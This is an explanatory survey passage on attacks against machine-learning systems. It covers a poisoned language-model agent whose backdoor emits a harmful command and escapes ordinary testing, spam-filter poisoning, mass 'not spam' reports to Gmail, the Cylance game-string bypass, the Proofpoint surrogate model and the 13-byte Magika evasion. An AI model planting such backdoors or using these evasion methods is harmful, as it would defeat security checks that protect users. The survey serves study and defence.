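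The backdoor was hard to find by ordinary testing. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples, and after pretraining their average score on standard tests was within one point of the clean models' average. Even testing with the trigger would have been misleading immediately after pretraining, when the success rate was low because the models had not yet learned the chat format in which the agent would later receive its requests.

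These 2026 studies all report the amount of poison as a share of the data, so they do not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant. The 0.1% in the agent study is also about 600 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. It is still unknown whether a few hundred documents could plant a backdoor that survives a developer's full training.

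## 2018 to 2026: Attacks on classifiers in use

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, usually on classifiers they had trained themselves. It is harder to find out whether anyone attacks classifiers in use the same way, because criminals do not publish their methods and companies rarely disclose their losses.

In 2006 the makers of spam filters disagreed about whether adding innocent words got spam past Bayesian filters, which combine the probabilities of words as naive Bayes does. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), an article for the security magazine Virus Bulletin, collected their claims. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, claimed that it did. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that such tricks had little success, although it saw them very often. The programmer Paul Graham, who had done much to popularise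 Bayesian filters, had argued in 2002 that the words would have to be typical of each recipient's own mail, such as the names of friends, and that spammers could not know them. Graham-Cumming, whose own filter, POPFile, was also Bayesian, noticed that each opinion suited its holder's product.

Both sides used "poisoning" to mean both adding words to spam to get it past a trained filter and corrupting the filter's training data. Graham-Cumming cited a 2004 test of the second kind, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one run and from 94% to 84% in another.

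Graham-Cumming also tried an attack of his own. Suppose "pills" occurs in 500 of the 5,000 spam emails a filter has learned from, or 10%. If the spammer sends 45,000 more emails that each contain only one meaningless word, the share falls to 1%, and "pills" becomes weaker evidence of spam. He tested this on 10,075 of his own emails with a filter that automatically trained on its own classifications. After 341,700 one-word emails, the filter caught just under 97% of real spam instead of 99.8%. That is about 3,400 one-word emails for each of the 101 spam messages that got through. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat. His conclusion did not cover what spammers were actually doing.

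### Mass reports to Gmail

Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

The spammers needed to know only that Gmail learns from its users' reports. They changed the labels on emails without changing the emails themselves, whereas the attackers of SpamBayes could not change labels. Bursztein gives no figures for how much the attempts changed the filter, so they are good evidence that spammers try to poison classifiers but don't show how well poisoning works.

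Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data. If honest users file 500,000 reports and 500 fake accounts file 1,000 each, the fake accounts supply half of all reports. Capping each account at ten reports cuts that share to about 1%, provided honest users rarely reach the cap. Spammers can respond by buying more accounts, which he says are for sale on black markets. He also advises comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and testing it on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content. Like RONI, a fixed test set can miss damage to messages unlike those it contains.

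One spammer also tried to evade Gmail's filter with a version of the good word attack. He had discovered that when an email contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last, so he filled an earlier, hidden one with the addresses of reputable websites. Malware authors could pay underground services to test their files against all the common antivirus programs. This resembles the active attacks of Lowd and Meek, except that a paid service makes the queries.

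### A video game's strings in malware

In July 2019 two researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber reported in *Cylance, I Kill You!* that they could get almost any malicious program past Cylance, an antivirus product built on a neural network. They said they were not experts in machine learning, but they had a copy of the product and could reverse-engineer it.

When detailed logging was on, Cylance wrote its scores to a log file, from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless. The researchers also found the program's scoring function and learned to call it directly, so they could test as many files as they liked without decrypting the model. The model used 7,000 features, many of them based only on the strings of text in a file. A separate list of exceptions covered a few dozen families of harmless programs, including a popular video game later identified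 as Rocket League.

The researchers guessed that the model had learned to trust strings from this game. They extracted about 5 MB of them and added them to the end of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords. Mimikatz's score rose from −852 to 999. They then cut the addition to 60 KB by keeping only the strings that the model used. When they attached these strings several times to each of 384 malicious files, Cylance marked 88.54% of the files as harmless. The programs still worked because the added text never runs.

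This is the good word attack with strings from a game instead of words from news articles. The main difference is that Skylight Cyber knew where to look from the list of exceptions, while the spammer had to find good words by guessing or querying the filter.

The strings worked by changing the main model's score. The researchers considered imitating a program on the list of exceptions, which could override the main model, but gave up because they would have had to match thousands of features. MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems, attributes the attack's success to this list, but the researchers' own account does not support that.

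BlackBerry Cylance, the vendor, replied that this was "not a universal bypass" but a way around one component of the product in certain circumstances, according to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. The attack succeeded 50% of the time in the company's own tests. The company released a patch three days after learning of the problem. The patch checked for signs of tampering, made the model more likely to flag files in which a few features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition.

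In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, judged the danger to be greater than the vendor did. It noted that even an unskilled attacker could append strings to a file without rewriting it. It expected the patch to stop these particular strings but thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to evade detection. Other vendors faced the same problem. In *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* (2019), a researcher at CrowdStrike, a competing company, described text appended to programs as an attack on such models and proposed a training method to resist it.

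### A copy of Proofpoint's spam score

Will Pearce and Nick Landers used a surrogate model to attack Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses. Proofpoint's product wrote the scores it calculated into the header of each email. Pearce and Landers sent many emails through the system, collected the scores and trained a small neural network, the surrogate, to predict them from the words in each message. They published the data and code in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019).

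They knew neither the model nor its training data, but they learned much more from the scores than they would have from a "blocked" or "delivered" result. They used the copy to find which words mattered. According to MITRE ATLAS, "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" made an email look safer, while "software", "99" and "unsub" made it look worse. Emails written with this knowledge then got better scores from the real system, which shows that the attack transferred to a commercial filter. The record gives no success rate.

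Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. It said the copied score was an intermediate result that the product did not use directly to block spam. It also said that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also used a second engine, which adapted to each recipient. An outsider could collect scores only if a customer's mail server returned undeliverable messages with the headers still attached. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reached that server, and said they could also switch the header off.

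These objections are plausible, and they also apply to many laboratory attacks, since fooling one model does not necessarily get an email delivered. But Proofpoint did not report testing its whole system against the attack.

The title of Proofpoint's response includes *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue, the main public list of software vulnerabilities. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain that security teams largely decide what to fix from this catalogue, and that US civilian agencies are in effect required to patch only the flaws it lists. The catalogue works best for mistakes in a particular version of a product, but a weakness that comes from the learning algorithm affects every product that uses the algorithm, and no single vendor can remove it. Spring and colleagues also saw no clear line of communication between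 the researchers who find such weaknesses and the people who run the systems.

### Attackers who do not compute gradients

Neither Skylight Cyber nor the Gmail spammers computed gradients. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that this is typical and that research on adversarial machine learning has drifted away from practice. They could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients, according to the summary of their finding in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

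Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords. One commercial detector of these pages includes a model that compares the look of a page with that of known brands. Phishers got past that model with simple changes made by hand, such as blurring, cropping or masking part of a logo. Other parts of the detector still caught the pages, according to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the MITRE ATLAS record of the case.

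Face recognition provides similar examples. MITRE ATLAS describes fraudsters who bought identity data and high-resolution photographs on the black market, used ordinary software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and fed the videos to a tax authority's face check through a fake phone camera. They then sent invoices in other people's names. In another case, a man forged driving licences with photographs of himself in different wigs, and some of his false claims for unemployment benefit passed the identity check. Neither attack required any knowledge of the classifier, nor did the attacks with copied fingerprints in Biggio and colleagues' tests.

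The criticism is strongest for network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that an outsider cannot read such a detector's weights or query it, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are a more practical threat. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks are not worth using there. Evasion can still be practical without gradients. The blending attack of Fogla and colleagues worked on real packets and used only byte frequencies in traffic that the attacker could observe.

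The lack of documented gradient attacks is only limited evidence that they are rare. A victim sees the altered file or email but not how the attacker calculated the change, and a successful evasion may leave no record. Still, nobody has produced the documented cases needed to support a claim that these attacks are common.

In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to compare researchers' assumptions with practice. All the threat models they examined applied to some systems in use, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that real attackers would seldom have.

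### Files that still have to work

Researchers can also overestimate an attack by changing a classifier's inputs to a combination of values that no real file or network connection could have. Suppose an intrusion detector records the number of packets in a connection, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. A connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. A gradient attack might evade detection by lowering the average to 100, but nobody can send such a connection without also changing the number of packets or the total bytes, and the detector may flag the connection because of that change.

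*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2020) sets out four conditions that an attack on real objects must meet. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the object must still do what it did before, it should look plausible to anyone who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning the defender does before classifying it. Changes also have side effects. If adding a harmless function lowers a malicious app's score by 3, but the code it needs brings in other features that raise the score by 2, the attacker gains only 1. A test that alters the list of features directly would measure a gain of 3 because it leaves out the features that come with the extra code.

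An attacker who edits real files can also have more freedom than a test on feature values allows. Biggio and colleagues let their attacker only add keywords to a PDF. The search program of Xu and colleagues also deleted and replaced objects, and it evaded both detectors with every file it tried. A test on feature values can therefore overstate or understate what an attacker can do, and the only way to check is to build the files and run them.

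### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

People who favour worst-case tests reply that today's attacks do not reliably predict future ones. If a classifier withstands the best possible attack, it will also withstand simpler attacks within the same budget. With neural networks, however, researchers can rarely be sure that they have tried the best attack, and the test does not cover attacks outside the budget.

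Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, looked for a system in use where computing a gradient would be the easy way to attack, and found one in Gmail. Scanning every attachment for every kind of malware would take too long, so a classifier called Magika first identifies each file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner for that type. An attacker who makes Magika mistake a PDF for another type of file doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

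Google had published Magika with its weights, and Gmail turned out to use the same model. The attack uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each byte, tries a random batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misclassify the file in 90% of cases. Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of a file, and 13 bytes is less than 1% of that maximum. With Gmail's permission, the researchers also showed that an altered file could get past the whole system, although they measured success mostly on Magika alone.

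The researchers acknowledge that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect limit to set on an attacker. Altered malware only has to keep working, whereas a person must still recognise an altered image as the same object. A thousand changed bytes in a part of the file that nobody sees are no more conspicuous than ten. The count is still useful for comparing defences. Against the researchers' improved version, a well-equipped attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, and Google has since installed that version in Gmail. Part of the gain probably comes from secrecy, because the new test assumed that the attacker could not see the exact model.

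The study shows that a gradient attack can be the easiest option when a company publishes the model it relies on. This does not contradict Apruzzese and colleagues, since the attackers were again researchers, all from Google. Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection. In a case recorded by MITRE ATLAS, researchers used gradients on a surrogate of Kaspersky's cloud-based malware detector. Most of the resulting files got past the real detector while still carrying their harmful code.

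### Attempts to spoil training data

Poisoned examples do not have to run, so they are easier to produce than disguised malware. According to MITRE ATLAS, someone took a sample of a common type of ransomware, made "mutant" versions with a program that rewrites executable files, and uploaded them to a platform from which antivirus companies get samples. Several companies began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files would not run. The uploads visibly affected the labels, but the record does not show whether the companies' detectors then made more mistakes on other files.

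Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was not a classifier, is a clearer case of damage. In 2016 Twitter users sent it many racist messages, some through a command that made it repeat whatever they wrote. Tay learned from these conversations and began producing similar messages unprompted.

More recently, people who object to how AI companies collect training data have begun to spoil it on purpose. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement whose members discuss flooding the web with misleading text so that future models will learn from it. Some artists use Nightshade, a program that alters images in ways that people hardly notice but that make it hard for models to learn from them. The article does not report that these attempts have made any commercial model worse, and it notes that companies filter their data before training.

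The language-model experiments with 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor, but many in the movement want to make models worse in general. That seems to depend on the share of text that is corrupted, so the experiments do not show whether the movement could succeed. In a hypothetical collection of 10 trillion tokens, corrupting 0.1% would take about 6 million documents of the length used in those experiments, and all of them would have to get through the company's filters. A small group with a narrower aim, such as planting a false claim about one product, would have a much easier task and would be harder to detect.
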